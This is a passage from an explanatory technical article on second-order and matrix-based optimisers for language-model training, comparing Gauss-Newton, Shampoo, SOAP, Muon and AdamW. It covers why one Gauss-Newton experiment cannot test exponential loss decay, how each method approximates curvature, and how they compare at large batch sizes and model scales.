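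Abreu and colleagues say their implementation is roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the computing times they list differ by much more. Training the larger model on 3 billion tokens took 6 to 20 hours on one graphics card with the standard optimisers, and one to three days on four cards with Gauss-Newton. The 1.5 figure may refer to the more efficient code in their appendix. They present the method as a way to measure what is possible, and leave the design of a practical optimiser to others.

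### The four conditions

J cannot have full row rank here, because a batch has 240 million tokens, each with one output per vocabulary entry, and the model has only 150 million weights. With 32,000 vocabulary entries, as in the original LLaMA models, J would have 7.7 trillion rows, and even five sequences would have more outputs than the model has weights.

The step is therefore a projection, as in other models with too few weights to produce every change in their outputs. For cross-entropy, Best McKay and colleagues show that Gauss-Newton replaces Newton's step in function space with the closest change that the weights can produce. Distance is weighted by H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, which gives little importance to logits whose probabilities are near 0 or 1.

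The steps are also large, since the line search chooses between a quarter of the Gauss-Newton step and the full step. Each step uses new text instead of the whole dataset, although the batches are so large that more data would hardly change the step.

The inverse is also approximate. Abreu and colleagues found that the choice of inner solver mattered and that it helped to start each solve from the weights the solver had reached before the previous line search. They take both as signs that the solver had not found the exact step. Their tuning also included a penalty on the length of the weight change, which acts as damping.

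Every run starts from a model that AdamW has trained on 5% of the usual amount of data (150 million tokens for the larger model), whereas the theorems for wide networks assume random initial weights.

The experiment meets none of the four conditions, so it cannot test the exponential law. The loss could not decay to zero anyway, because the same words can have different continuations. In the 54-step run, the loss fell below 3.75 within ten steps, and the remaining 44 steps lowered it by at most another 0.5. Without knowing the lowest loss the model can reach, we can't tell whether the loss decayed exponentially toward it. The runs do measure how many steps training takes with a given approximation at very large batch sizes, for two small models and short training runs.

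### How Shampoo, SOAP and Muon approximate the matrix

Practical optimisers treat each weight matrix separately. In the 150-million-weight model, a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights has a Gauss-Newton block with 5.6 trillion entries. Shampoo replaces this block with two small matrices, built from the gradient G of the weight matrix:

L = Σ G Gᵀ, R = Σ GᵀG

The sums run over past steps, and together L and R have only 10 million entries. The update is −η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

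Morwani, Shapira and Vyas (2024) explain in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* that Shampoo's matrix can be read as an approximation of either the Gauss-Newton matrix or the average outer product of the gradients. In both cases, the square of Shampoo's matrix is close to the best approximation by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, the form K-FAC uses.

Shampoo differs from natural gradient descent in two ways that matter for the decay rates. It normally uses gradients computed from the training labels, which makes its matrix closer to the empirical Fisher than to the true one. It also applies an inverse square root because, as *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) explains, its design follows the optimiser AdaGrad. If a method divided by the square root of JᵀJ, an error component with eigenvalue λ would decay at the rate λ/√λ = √λ. In the two-point regression, the rates would be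 1.41 and 0.14, so their ratio would fall from 100 to 10, rather than to 1 as in natural gradient descent.

SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenbases of L and R, runs AdamW there and rotates the result back. It therefore keeps Adam's square root but applies it along better-chosen axes.

Muon keeps no running average of the curvature. It averages recent gradients into one matrix, M = U Σ Vᵀ, and replaces all its singular values with 1, which gives the update U Vᵀ. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shampoo without averaging over steps does the same to a single gradient. Shampoo's factors L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) each divide every singular value σ by √σ, so together they turn it into 1.

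In practice, Muon avoids the singular value decomposition by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the matrix. The version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses eight steps to bring the singular values close to 1 and two more to stabilize them. Each of the last two steps turns a singular value s into 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, so 0.9 becomes 1.002.

Setting these singular values to 1 makes the weight changes equally large along all singular directions of M, but it does not make the prediction errors decay equally fast. For a weight matrix with a single entry, Muon without momentum uses only the sign of the gradient. If f = θ and the learning rate is 0.1, an error of 1 falls linearly, to 0.9, then 0.8 and so on. If f = 10θ, an error of 10 falls by 1 per step instead of 0.1. Near the target, the prediction jumps back and forth unless the learning rate shrinks.

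Dang and colleagues provide evidence that the curvature stays uneven under Muon in a real language model. They increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through training, which raised the loss relative to a run that kept small batches. They also tested using small-batch updates only in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, with sharpness measured after accounting for Muon's effect on the gradient. This removed up to 59.5% of the gap over the next 1,024 small-batch steps, while using small-batch updates in 768 random directions removed at most 3%.

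### Use at scale

At ordinary batch sizes, the newer optimisers have a smaller lead. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared eleven methods with batches of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. SOAP and a version of Muon with weight decay beat AdamW in short runs of a model with 124 million weights, but AdamW narrowed the gap as training went on. Abreu and colleagues' runs on 3 billion tokens were short by this standard.

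The ranking of optimisers can also change with batch size. Dang and colleagues tuned five optimisers separately at each size and trained on about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it came third, with a validation loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's.

Developers have nevertheless adopted Muon for some of the largest open models. DeepSeek used it for most of a model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, and kept AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer. DeepSeek cites faster convergence and greater stability. In July 2026, Kimi announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights, trained with a variant of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

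Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the methods on models with up to 72 billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The standard code updated SOAP's eigenvectors only every ten steps and left out the current gradient, and training diverged with an 8-billion-weight model. Updating them at every step with the current gradient, together with a better estimate of L and R, removed the loss spikes. The repaired SOAP did slightly better than Muon, and both kept training well at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse.

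Lower training loss did not improve every test score. With twice AdamW's batch size, Muon raised the 72-billion-weight model's average on coding tests from 59.0 to 63.5, but its average on mathematics fell from 84.0 to 80.8.

These models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so each expert trains on only part of the batch. In the model that Khona and colleagues trained with 100 million tokens per batch, each token used 8 of 128 experts. If the load was even, each expert saw about 6 million tokens per step. Most of the weights therefore trained at a batch size not far above the 4 million tokens at which Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed equally well in Abreu and colleagues' much smaller model.
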